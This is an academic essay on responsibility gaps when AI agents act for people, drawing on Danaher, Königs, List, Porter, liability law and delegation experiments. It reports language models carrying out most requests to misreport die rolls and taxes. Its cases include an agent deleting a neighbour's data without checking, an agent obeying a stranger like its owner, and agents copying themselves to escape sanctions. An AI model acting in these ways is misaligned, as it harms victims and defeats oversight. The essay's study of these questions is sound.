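Part of Danaher's argument is psychological. People readily see agency behind events, and they will punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. He also cites Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people tend to match punishment to blameworthiness, though they may say they favour deterrence. The other part is moral. Danaher holds that people deserve retributive punishment only if they intended the harm, or were reckless or grossly negligent about it. For much the same reasons as Matthias and Sparrow, he doubts that robots or their makers will usually meet this standard. Even if the makers are somewhat at fault, their blame may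 be too slight for the gravity of the harm, especially when a large team shares that blame.

The gap is therefore between the punishment people want and what anyone deserves. Danaher concedes that a strict retributivist could see no problem here, since no guilty person is escaping punishment. But he worries that frustrated people may turn on scapegoats, or lose trust in the courts and punish suspects themselves. Manufacturers who deserve blame could also design robots to attract it instead.

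Some evidence supports the first of these fears. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans owned by a different company, Waymo, and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

One proposal is to hold senior managers responsible for whatever their company's machines do, as commanders are for their troops. Managers would know this in advance, which makes it fairer. But Danaher recalls the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, who was executed for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes. It can also be hard to identify the commander. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* notes that automated cars often come from complex development networks without a clear hierarchy.

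Danaher's standard for punishment is stricter than the standard for fitting resentment. Omar's mother could fairly resent the manager who set the default even if he was only negligent and didn't deserve prison. On Shoemaker's account, the aim of her anger is to make him grasp what he did, which a prison sentence might not do. A retribution gap can therefore exist even where someone is accountable.

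Königs doubts that defenders of responsibility gaps have shown when such gaps arise. He imagines an engineer who designs, programs and operates an autonomous vehicle by herself. She makes no effort to anticipate risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She couldn't predict or control what it did, but she is plainly to blame. Königs questions whom a machine's autonomy could excuse if it doesn't excuse people who are negligent, reckless or malicious. Careful people don't need an excuse, since they would be blameless with an ordinary machine too.

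Omar's case suggests that the agent's autonomy removes a wrong someone would otherwise have had to commit, but doesn't excuse anything Ana did. With Carl in charge, Omar's warning would have gone unheeded only if Carl had ignored it, which would have been wrong. Königs finds no difference between what autonomous and conventional machines excuse, but the loss of blame appears only when we compare the agent with a human delegate.

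Königs also argues that any gaps would be relatively harmless. Critics fear that people will stop taking care if they can't fairly be blamed, punished or made to pay, but he replies that careless people can still fairly face all three. This is a good answer to the fear that delegators could do as they liked. But he assumes that responsibility is either present or entirely absent, whereas Danaher also worries about blame that is too weak. If Ana would be blamed only slightly, she has little incentive to open the help page, even though a life may depend on it.

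Königs is surely right that it would be odd to wish for more blameworthiness in the world just so people could satisfy their desire to blame. Nobody should wish that Carl had read Omar's message and ignored it so that Omar's mother had someone to hate. But this doesn't make scapegoating less likely. Königs expects people to blame some of those involved too much and others too little, partly because nobody knows exactly how much care a new technology requires.

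### Many hands

Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands in government. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* explains that so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to identify who is morally responsible for the result. People who act as part of a group also tend to play down the ethical significance of what they do. Sometimes a better investigation would find the culprit, but the problem is deeper when investigators have found everyone involved and nobody did anything very wrong.

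Suppose twenty people at the developer and the platform each had to run one check on the repair agent before its release. Each check, done properly, had an independent 20% chance of revealing that the agent closes dangerous messages. If n people run their checks properly, the chance that the flaw gets through is 0.8ⁿ.

| Checks skipped | Chance that the flaw gets through |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 1.4% |
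| 10 | 10.7% |
| 15 | 32.8% |
| 20 | 100% |

Someone who skips a check when the other nineteen people run theirs adds less than a third of a percentage point to the risk that a flaw gets through. If all twenty skip, the flaw is certain to get through. Each may be guilty of only a small lapse, and twenty small lapses don't amount to a serious wrong by any one person.

However, the excuse that one check hardly matters works only for people who believe the others are doing theirs. If nineteen people have skipped their checks, the last check would reduce the risk from 100% to 80%, so anyone who knows this has a strong reason to run it. A supervisor who knew that nobody was running the checks would be seriously at fault, even though she hadn't skipped one herself. This fits the view in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* that responsibility gaps come from how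 delegation is structured rather than complexity.

Llorca Albareda tries to reduce the AI responsibility gap to older problems of this kind, starting from the claim that the gap depends on a failure of control and then asking what sort of agent an AI system is. If the system is a moral agent that can be responsible, we should think of it in terms of responsible collective agency, as List and Pettit think of companies. If it can't be responsible, even if it is a moral agent in some weaker sense, we are left with the problem of many hands. On this view, AI adds new things for people to be responsible for, such as enormous databases and the criteria used in training, and it has a greater impact than other technologies because its systems are so numerous and widespread.

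We can test the reduction by imagining that one engineer did everything. If she skipped all twenty checks, she would be grossly negligent, so in that case the division of labour diluted the blame. But if she ran all twenty carefully and missed the flaw through bad luck, she would have done nothing seriously wrong, yet a human clerk who read Omar's message and closed it would have been gravely to blame. Division of labour can't explain why that blame is missing, because one person did all the work. Llorca Albareda could call the result an ordinary accident, but then it isn't a problem of many hands either.

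### The accountability horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove a theorem about when it is possible to divide responsibility among people and AI agents. In their model, each participant receives a share of responsibility between 0 and 1 for each type of outcome. They lay down four axioms:

- *Attributability*: only participants who causally affected the outcome receive a share.
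- *Foreseeability bound*: nobody's share exceeds the probability of the outcome, given what they did and what they knew at the time.
- *Non-vacuity*: at least one share reaches some minimum size.
- *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

"Attributability" here means only causal responsibility.

The theorem concerns feedback loops containing at least one human and one AI agent. For example, a doctor reads a system's recommendation and sends back an updated diagnosis, which affects the next recommendation. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure how far each AI agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They multiply the two numbers and take the lowest product in the loop, here called *A*.

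Tibebu and Shemtaga then show that for some outcomes of the loop, no participant's foresight can exceed 1 − *A*. In a loop of *n* participants, the shares of responsibility then total at most *n*(1 − *A*). If *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, that total is less than 1, and no division satisfies all the axioms. With three participants, the threshold is about 0.67. If *A* is 0.7, each can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, which leaves at least a tenth unallocated. Auditing doesn't help unless it also makes the agents less autonomous. Their hospital example, at 0.175, is well below the threshold, and their financial trading example, at 0.621, is just below it. They also tested the result on 3,000 simulated systems, which they say confirms that the model is internally consistent but not that it describes real systems.

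The mathematics is partly right about the knowledge condition, since a group can produce a result that none of its members could have predicted. But the shares don't measure moral accountability, because the foreseeability bound rules out too much blame. A drunk driver might have a 1% chance of hitting someone on the way home. If she does, her share can be no more than 0.01, although she is seriously to blame. Unless other people could foresee the crash much better than she could, most of the responsibility is unallocated, even though no AI was involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that a legitimate division exists below the threshold avoids this only by assuming that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 1.

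Completeness is also wrong for blame. If two people deliberately poison a third, each can be fully to blame, and if lightning kills someone, nobody is. Tibebu and Shemtaga support the axiom by noting that courts can hold each of several defendants liable for an entire indivisible harm. That practice seems to count against their argument, because it doesn't require responsibility to be divided into shares.

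The axioms leave out regard for others, so a careful surgeon who foresees a likely death could receive a larger share of responsibility than a reckless driver. They also allow AI agents to hold shares, so a division could satisfy all four axioms while giving most of the responsibility to machines, which Matthias and Sparrow would consider a gap. The theorem doesn't apply to Omar's death if the agent simply closed his message, because there was no feedback loop.

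### Liability without blame

Someone has to decide who pays for the harm, even if nobody is much to blame. Danaher notes that claimants in negligence cases often have to show that the harm was reasonably foreseeable, which is difficult when a machine learns to do something unexpected. But the law can make people pay even when they are not at fault, through strict or vicarious liability, or compensate victims from an insurance fund. Danaher therefore thinks gaps in compensation are much easier to close than the retribution gap.

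Königs distinguishes blame from *moral liability for damages*, a moral duty to compensate someone for damage one has caused, and suggests that even blameless people might have this duty. Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, argues that fallible people acting in an uncertain world can owe repair for harm they cause. She thinks society should plan for this by balancing incentives to innovate against the need to help victims of unintended side effects. The platform is a good candidate for such a duty because it profits from an agent whose occasional failures harm tenants.

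*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a scheme proposed by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard, based on medieval English animal law. They classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be held accountable for them. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, whose owner pays for the harm it does. A system that prioritises emergency patients is like a pit bull and needs closer regulation. Open models that thousands of people copy and modify are like foxes, and dangerous systems beyond anyone's control are like wolves. The categories are meant for managing risk, so we can't use them to decide whom to resent. They can also be hard to apply in advance, since an agent that sorts repair requests might be classed as a Pomeranian before a boiler failure shows that its mistakes can be dangerous.

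California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or point to other people's fault, so arguments about control and knowledge remain available. Ana couldn't defend herself by saying that the agent closed Omar's message on its own, but she could argue that she had no way to foresee it.

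Under Colorado's 2026 rule, developers and deployers can share fault, which matters when each blames the other. Shares that add up to 100% make sense here because there is a fixed sum of money to pay, but they don't show that the developer is less to blame whenever the deployer is more to blame.

The EU revised its Product Liability Directive specifically with AI in mind (Buddeberg, 2026), and the new version applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after sale, so a developer can't assume that what the system learns later is someone else's responsibility. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one.

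The Directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, so Omar's family might have a claim. Ben would not, because under its recitals discrimination and purely economic loss don't trigger liability by themselves. He would have to rely on other law, such as rules against discrimination. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made some fault-based claims easier by letting courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, and AIhub describes the withdrawal as part of a wider regulatory retreat. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still finds essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

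### What compensation leaves undone

Omar's mother could receive a payment from the developer's insurer without anyone admitting fault. The money might pay for the funeral and replace the support he gave her. If she is angry because nobody took the danger to him seriously, the money doesn't give her the acknowledgement she wants.

*Find the Gap* suggests why she may not get it. The people inside an autonomous system rarely have roles that bring them into contact with the people it harms. The manager who set the default may never hear of Omar. Insurance can make it more likely that he never does, because the claim goes to people who had nothing to do with the decision. It also protects him from the cost, so he has less reason to change the default unless the insurer insists.

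Königs suggests other ways to show respect for the dead when nobody is to blame, such as governments building monuments to people killed by autonomous weapons or commanders observing a minute of silence. These gestures may be sincere, but they are too general for someone whose complaint is about one unread message. It would probably mean more to Omar's mother if the manager met her, read the message and told her what he had changed. He could do this even if his own fault was slight, though he shouldn't exaggerate it to make her feel better.

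## Whether an AI agent can bear any of the three

In both Ben's rejection in the goal version and Omar's death, some responsibility that would have fallen on Carl now falls on nobody. It would have fallen on the agent if the agent had met the conditions for responsibility. *Find the Gap*, by Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant, reports wide agreement that today's autonomous systems can't be responsible for their actions. But the arguments for this conclusion concern different facets, and an agent could fail the conditions for one facet without failing them for all three.

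### Traits and cares

Ana's agent may well have stable dispositions. Suppose it ranks people on disability benefit below otherwise identical applicants in 95 runs out of 100, however she words the request. Other landlords would want to know that. But a stable disposition isn't enough for attributability in Shoemaker's strict sense, which requires cares and commitments. A supermarket trolley that always pulls to the left also has a stable disposition, but nobody thinks less of it, because it has no cares or commitments.

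Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models have no commitments. A deliberate lie to a friend expresses a course of action that the liar has taken on and can later defend or disown, whereas a blow struck during an epileptic seizure does not. Keshet holds that commitment requires thoughts that mean something to the one who has them, and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own. A thermometer has neither. It is faulty rather than mistaken when it gives a wrong reading, and its reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way.

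Keshet thinks a language model is like the thermometer. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore produce different answers. Keshet points out that this randomness makes an output unpredictable but doesn't give it an author, though it may look like choosing.

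He is right, but randomness doesn't count against authorship either. An operator can set a model to always pick the most probable word, and this wouldn't bring it any closer to having commitments. How the model got its probabilities matters more. Keshet says that models learn to predict human text and don't generate their own during training, but this describes only the first stage. Developers usually then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. This can make a model cautious or eager to please across many tasks, which looks more like a trait than something copied from human text.

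Such traits may belong to the agent even though developers put them there. Porter makes a similar argument about goals. If an employer tells her to make 100 widgets a day, that becomes her goal even though she didn't set it, and nobody chooses the goal of staying alive. Likewise, a cruel person's acts are attributable to him even if a terrible childhood made him cruel. Comparing training to manipulation raises a harder problem, because we hesitate to judge someone by what they do after a manipulator has secretly installed their desires. Training may be less troubling in one respect, since there was no earlier character for it to override.

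It is also unclear whose trait it would be. The same model may serve thousands of landlords, each with separate instructions and stored notes. If the distrust of people on benefits comes from the model itself, it would appear in many agents besides Ana's. If the agent picked it up from her old emails, she could remove it by deleting a file, whereas Carl would take his contempt with him to his next job. In the message version, the agent also obeyed a stranger as readily as it had obeyed Ana, which suggests that it has few purposes of its own.

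Still, calling an agent reckless or servile can be accurate, and Ana could sensibly stop using it for that reason, just as Tom might stop relying on Nadia. Disdain would be fitting only if the agent cared about something, and a consistent record of rejecting people doesn't show that it does.

### Reasons and judgments

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, makes the case for machine responsibility by comparing AI systems to companies. He starts with intentional agency, which requires something like beliefs, something like goals, and a capacity to act on them. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it is an intentional agent, but so are many animals that nobody holds responsible. To be fit to be held responsible, List argues, an agent must also meet three conditions:

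- It can judge its choices as right or wrong and respond to those judgments.
- It has, or can reasonably get, the information it needs to judge them.
- It has enough control to choose between its options.

A company can meet these conditions if it has suitable procedures, such as an ethics committee that can stop a project. Outsiders can then challenge its decisions with reasons, which makes it what Pettit calls "conversable". List sees no reason in principle why electronics couldn't support the same capacities, and he regards companies as AI systems made of people. But he didn't think the AI systems of 2021 met the conditions.

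The comparison is attractive because when a company causes harm, its members may also bear less responsibility than the harm seems to call for. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but nobody bore a degree of legal responsibility that seemed adequate. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that a company can bear responsibility over and above that of its members. He doesn't infer this from the shortfall alone, since a hurricane can also do enormous damage for which few people are to blame, and the hurricane isn't responsible.

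However, a ferry company considers an objection to its safety procedures through members who understand the objection, and an AI agent has no such members. List replies that a different mechanism could make an AI system conversable. That may be true, but the example of companies doesn't show that such a mechanism exists. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that machines would qualify as moral agents even if they had the necessary control and knowledge.

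Today's language models are at least conversable in the everyday sense. If Ben writes that receiving a benefit doesn't show whether he pays his rent, the agent may well reply thoughtfully. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) suggests that List and Pettit's theory starts to break down when applied to AI, partly because AI systems may be able to represent complex moral judgments. But representing a judgment may not be the same as making one, just as Carl can state the case for accepting people on benefits without believing it.

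Keshet denies that models make judgments. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, and he thinks it cannot reconcile the two or treat either as binding. He also thinks models fail Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that agents respond to reasons, because statistical correlations govern what they write.

This last step needs more argument. A description of someone's neurons wouldn't mention reasons either, yet the person may respond to reasons. Keshet would say that a model's states also have to mean something to the model. His evidence is that models learn mostly from words, with little contact with what the words refer to, and that even models trained on images often rely more on text and describe things that aren't in the images. This is a reasonable ground for doubt, but it weakens as agents act on things outside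 the conversation and observe the results.

People are also prone to inconsistency and invented reasons, so these faults don't settle whether an AI agent can be answerable. Vallor and Vierkant cite evidence that people often don't know why they acted and make up an explanation when asked, much as chatbots do. We still hold those people answerable, so it is more useful to ask what happens after a challenge. If Ben persuaded Carl, Carl would treat the next applicant on benefits differently, but an argument that people born on Tuesdays make better tenants wouldn't persuade him.

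An agent could fail in either respect. It might concede Ben's point but reject another disabled applicant an hour later because it kept no record of the conversation, or it might agree just as politely with an irrelevant objection about Tuesdays. Developers can test for both failures. An agent that reliably passed would be responding to reasons in a way that a puppy who destroys a couch can't. Whether this counts as judging in the full sense depends on unresolved questions about minds, but Ben could at least argue with the agent and possibly change who gets the flat.

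### The comparison with psychopaths

Shoemaker's psychopath is open to disdain but not to resentment, and so is a model of an agent that is open to some responses but not others. An AI agent that fluently explains why discrimination is wrong while rejecting Ben seems to be similar.

Sinnott-Armstrong's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* reports experiments that support part of this account. He holds that accountability requires people to appreciate moral reasons, not just be able to state them. He and his collaborators gave prisoners a priming task, which measures whether words such as "murder" automatically trigger a negative response. The effect takes less than a second and is hard to fake. Prisoners who scored low for psychopathy showed the effect. In high scorers it was much weaker or absent, although unpleasant things unrelated to morality affected them normally.

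Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths aren't accountable for serious wrongs such as murder. He thinks courts should still confine them securely for treatment, after finding them not guilty by reason of insanity or using a similar doctrine. This part of the comparison applies easily to AI agents, because the letting platform can withdraw a dangerous agent without settling whether anyone should resent it.

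His test doesn't work for language models, though. A model would presumably pass it, having learned from a vast amount of text that "murder" goes with condemnation. A quick negative response is evidence of an attitude behind the words in people, but in a model it might reflect only that learned association.

A psychopath also has interests of his own. He may want money or status and hurt people to get it, which is why others can call him cruel and not just dangerous. The agent that closed Omar's message as a duplicate made a sorting error and wanted nothing from him. The case would be harder if the log showed that the agent had recognised the signs of carbon monoxide poisoning and closed the message anyway to clear its queue. Talbert's simpler kind of anger at cruelty might then be fitting.

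A psychopath may be unable to understand the anger of a victim's mother, but he understands what he would lose by spending ten years in prison. If an AI agent can neither understand her anger nor care about being punished, it is further from accountability than he is.

### Vulnerability and regard

Vallor and Vierkant consider this invulnerability more important than any lack of knowledge or control. They draw on philosophers who see responsible agency as a skill that people have to maintain, like mountain biking, and who think blame helps maintain it. Suppose a doctor misses a diagnosis, leaving her patient permanently disabled, and can't say why she got it wrong. The patient's pain and sense of betrayal can still make the doctor more careful.

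Suppose an AI system misdiagnoses a patient, and a medical professional only checks a sample of the system's results. The machine can't feel shame, and the professional, one of a large team, has never met the patient. Vallor and Vierkant think the professional's distance from the patient is the bigger problem, since she, unlike the machine, could be moved by the patient. To show that the machine's opacity isn't what matters most, they imagine that she had invented, built and deployed the system alone. She might be just as unable to explain the error, but she would clearly have to answer to the patient.

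One could object that complaints can improve a machine without hurting its feelings, because developers can use them to retrain it. Gogoshin argues that reliably following moral norms is enough for a machine to be responsible. Vallor and Vierkant reply that the improvement depends on people who understand the moral reasons. Steering an asteroid away from Earth, for example, doesn't make the asteroid responsible. This reply is good when engineers make every correction, but it would be less convincing for an agent that accepted Ben's point and revised its own criteria, though such an agent might still not care about Ben.

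Porter thinks a machine could come to show regard for people, so humans alone are responsible for what present systems do, but this need not always be true. She first rules out definitions of moral agency that are too broad. A malarial mosquito does grave harm, but not for moral reasons, so any definition that makes it a moral agent must be wrong. She argues that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's influential 2004 account would include the mosquito, because it requires only that a moral agent interact with its surroundings, act independently, adapt and be able to cause good or evil.

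Porter herself proposes that a machine would act morally if it learned, without explicit training, to put someone else's needs before its own goal. In her example, Jacinta's car is driving to the supermarket when it detects a person lying on the pavement beside three small children. It leaves its planned route, stops and calls an ambulance.

Porter accepts that the car might do this because helping people improves its performance in the long run, and replies that humans benefit from altruism too. But this explanation makes the example much less persuasive, because a car that stops only to improve its performance is using the person on the pavement as a means to that end. Stopping in situations where this had never improved its performance would be better evidence of regard. Porter also grants that moral agency isn't enough for responsibility, since small children can comfort someone without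 having the control and understanding that responsibility requires. Her argument therefore supports a possibility, and she doesn't claim that any existing machine has realised it.

### Personhood and sanctions

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose setting aside questions about what machines are really like. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can separate. For example, a society could make an AI agent subject to sanctions without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

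Leibo and colleagues use maritime law as a precedent. A ship can do great harm while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay a claim. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harms someone, a court could seize its funds or stop its software. For agents with owners, they suggest a version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner let a slave use in business. The modern equivalent would be capital or insurance registered to cover the damage an agent might do.

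They want sanctions to deter agents, satisfy people's desire for retribution, remove faulty systems and correct bad behaviour. Removal and correction can work even if the agent feels nothing, and so can deterrence if the agent plans around the prospect of losing its money. Omar's mother might feel better if a court ordered the repair agent's deletion, but she would get only the appearance of retribution if the agent can't understand or suffer.

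Leibo and colleagues also acknowledge that, in practice, an agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as a company can close to escape its debts and reopen under another name. People can't escape their bodies and reputations so easily. For agents, Leibo and colleagues think institutions would have to create artificial obstacles.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) also starts from the purpose of accountability, but reaches the opposite conclusion, that if this purpose is to maintain or improve society, only humans should count as moral agents. This seems right wherever people can control the system, as they can at the letting platform. The maritime model is more useful when there is nobody left to sue. Even then, it fits imperfectly, because arresting a ship puts pressure on an owner who wants it back, and with an ownerless agent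 there is nobody to pressure.

The *peculium* also carries a danger, because it capped the slave owner's liability at the value of the fund. If a platform could put £500 in an agent's account and owe nothing more, Omar's family would be worse off than if the agent had no legal status. List wants to prevent companies from escaping liability by saying that "the algorithm did it", a defence similar to the one Air Canada tried over its chatbot. He would permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility.

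*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous when there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that agreements to transfer liability can plausibly fill a gap only if there is an independent reason to hold a group, such as the company, responsible.

### What the humans would keep

If an AI agent did acquire one of the facets, cases of human delegation suggest that the people around it would usually keep theirs. Porter discusses a lawyer who evicts a poor tenant for a landlord, knowing that the tenant will become homeless. The philosopher Frances Kamm holds only the landlord responsible for the homelessness. Jeff McMahan replies that acting for a client doesn't make the eviction permissible, because the lawyer could resign. Porter concludes that the lawyer and the landlord are both responsible.

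She says a delegate shares responsibility if they knowingly carry out a wrongful task they were free to refuse, or if they deliberately go beyond their instructions. If machines became capable of either, she thinks they could share responsibility too, but the humans who decided to delegate would remain responsible. In the rule version, an agent that understood the injustice and applied Ana's rule anyway would be a wrongdoer along with Ana, just as Carl would.

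In the goal version, the agent would mostly supply the missing character for the rejection to express, or the missing judgment that the agent could defend to Ben, but Ana would still have to answer for the arrangement.

List compares designers to parents, who aren't normally responsible for what their adult children do. But developers have much less claim to be excused because, unlike parents, they can come close to testing an agent on ten thousand simulated tenants before releasing it and correcting every copy after a complaint.

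A responsible delegate can still somewhat reduce the care a delegator owes. Ana can leave Carl alone with applicants partly because he understands what he owes them and could lose his job if he mistreated them. This helps to excuse her if he unexpectedly steals Ben's watch. An agent with the same understanding, and as much to lose, might make it reasonable for her to check less. Legal personhood alone wouldn't, because a registration number and a bank balance don't make an agent more likely to notice that Omar is in danger. Ana and the platform would have as much reason to read his message as before.

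## Experiments on how people delegate to AI and assign blame

Whether Ana is to blame for Ben's rejection doesn't depend on how many people would blame her. But if people who delegate unpleasant decisions usually escape blame, others will have a reason to delegate them too. If people can't blame a machine, they may blame someone who doesn't deserve it. Economists and psychologists have tested both possibilities, starting with human delegates.

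### Punishing the delegate

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. One student could give everyone 5 points, or choose an unfair split that gave 9 points each to herself and a second student and 1 each to the two recipients. She could also hand the decision to the second student, who had the same financial interest in being unfair and couldn't refuse to decide. One recipient could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

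In the main version, with 144 participants, recipients took an average of 4.27 points from a first student who chose the unfair split herself. If she delegated and the second student chose it, they took 1.31 points from her and 3.96 from him. Avoiding punishment was a strong motive for delegating, as 17% delegated when recipients couldn't punish anyone and 56% did when they could. After punishment, first students who delegated earned an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for those who chose the fair split and 4.73 for those who chose the unfair one. When other students played ten rounds, recipients continued to punish delegators less, and delegation became more common.

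Taking points from someone is a sanction, so the experiment bears on accountability. Recipients acted as if most of the accountability had passed to the delegate. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people judge each player by how much their action raised the probability of the unfair result. Given the choices students made, that probability started at about 39%. Delegating raised it to 40%, because 40% of delegates were unfair, and the delegate's decision then raised it to 100%. On this measure, the delegator bears less than 2% of the responsibility. Recipients punished the delegator more than this measure would predict, taking about a quarter of the points they took from the two students from the delegator.

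The measure doesn't account for why the student delegated. A student who wants the unfair split but would rather have someone else choose it shows the recipients as little regard as one who chooses it openly. The low punishment is therefore good evidence that people who delegate can escape blame, but it isn't good evidence that they deserve to.

In another version, the first student could delegate only to a computerised die with a 40% chance of an unfair result. Recipients took 2.98 points from her if the die produced the unfair split and 4.64 if she chose it herself. The die reduced her punishment by about a third, whereas a human delegate had reduced it by more than two-thirds. As with the die, nobody can usefully fine an AI agent, but it appears to make a choice, as a human delegate does, so these results don't make clear how people would treat someone who delegated to one.

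### Cheating through a machine

Delegation can also change what people are willing to have done for them. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked US participants to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each spot reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple computer program to do it. In the first study (597 participants), those assigned to a program had to use it, while in the second (801 participants), they could choose whether to. The two studies produced similar results.

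| Method | What the participant decided | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | What to report after each roll | 95% |
| Writing rules | What the program should report for each number rolled | About 75% |
| Choosing examples | Which of three sets of past reports to train the program on | About 50% |
| Setting a goal | Where to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

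Köbis and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because people find it morally uncomfortable to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can hardly avoid noticing that this is a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the program. On this account, a vague goal weakens people's sense that the resulting lie is their own.

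The behaviour fits this explanation, but there is little direct evidence about how participants felt. At the end, they rated how guilty and responsible they felt, but Köbis and colleagues could not clearly interpret the answers. Vagueness also doesn't explain why people who wrote rules cheated more than those who reported in person, which the researchers hadn't expected. Perhaps it is easier to decide on a lie once, in advance, than to tell it repeatedly while looking at the die.

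The 15% figure also depends on how the researchers defined honesty. The dial had seven settings, and they counted only the one for maximum accuracy as honest, so a participant who chose the setting next to it counted as a partial cheat. The main findings hold when they compare the reported totals instead. But a dial that offers profit as an option may look like permission to cheat. Changing the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" made little difference, but it doesn't remove that worry.

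These studies bear mainly on attributability. People who set the dial may have felt less ownership of the lies, but it doesn't follow that the lies weren't theirs. The program could increase profit only by misreporting the die, so anyone who understood the task and chose maximum profit was asking for lies. A vague goal is a much better excuse when there are acceptable ways to achieve it, as there are with Ana's goal, because an agent can find a reliable tenant without discriminating against anyone.

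Many real cases fall between these two. Köbis and colleagues mention rent-setting software marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued the company behind it over the software in 2024, alleging illegal price-fixing. A landlord could use such software wanting only higher rents and never ask how it produced them.

People don't seem to be much more willing to ask a machine to cheat than a person. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no significant difference between those for the chatbot and those for the human. In a similar experiment on tax, participants wanted the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

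The human and AI delegates differed far more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 60% of such requests in the tax task and 95% in the die task. All four date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each request reduced cheating the most. With a general reminder about fairness and integrity, every model except GPT-4 still mostly cheated in the die task.

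When participants could choose delegates by their records, they preferred dishonest ones, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. They seemed to value compliance. A delegator who selects an agent because it cheats is responsible for the cheating, no matter how little she says in her instructions.

### Where jurors put the AI system's blame

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people want to blame an AI system but the law doesn't let them. They asked 199 US participants to act as jurors and judge two of four fictional cases each, giving 398 records. In one case, a restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix his slow website, and the agent deletes the records of a neighbour's shop from a server the two businesses share. In another, an AI system reveals passages from an unpublished novel. The other two involve a cloned voice used in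 a fake kidnapping and an AI-written diet followed by a man with kidney disease. Each case has a user, a company that deployed the system, and a victim who lost $100,000.

The jurors first learned a legal definition of fault. An action counts as a fault if a careful person wouldn't have done it, the harm probably wouldn't have happened without it, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. This overlaps with the conditions for accountability, but someone can be at fault in this sense without being a fitting target of resentment. The experiment then had three phases:

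1. Jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system.
2. They learned that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and divided the 100% among the other three.
3. They learned how their percentages would affect compensation, and divided the fault again with a calculator showing who would pay what.

In the first phase, 69 (36%) of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks in both cases gave the AI system some fault at least once. Jurors did so most often in the novel and deleted-data cases, in nearly 40% of the records for each. One juror gave the agent that deleted the data 65% of the fault because it hadn't checked with anyone first. Jurors who blamed the AI system were at most slightly more inclined than the others to think that the AI systems they used in daily life could plan or feel, so they apparently didn't need to believe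 it had a mind to blame it.

The jurors also tended to divide fault according to who they thought should or could have prevented the harm. In the second phase, when a juror thought one of the three remaining parties had more of a duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, the juror gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with the 58% expected if the same percentages were randomly reassigned.

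The table shows three jurors who gave identical answers about the novel in the first phase. Its author had emailed it to an editor friend, who uploaded it to the AI system for feedback. The company trained the system on users' files unless they opted out, and other users could later retrieve long excerpts of the novel.

| | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
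| All three jurors, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror P167, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror P099, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
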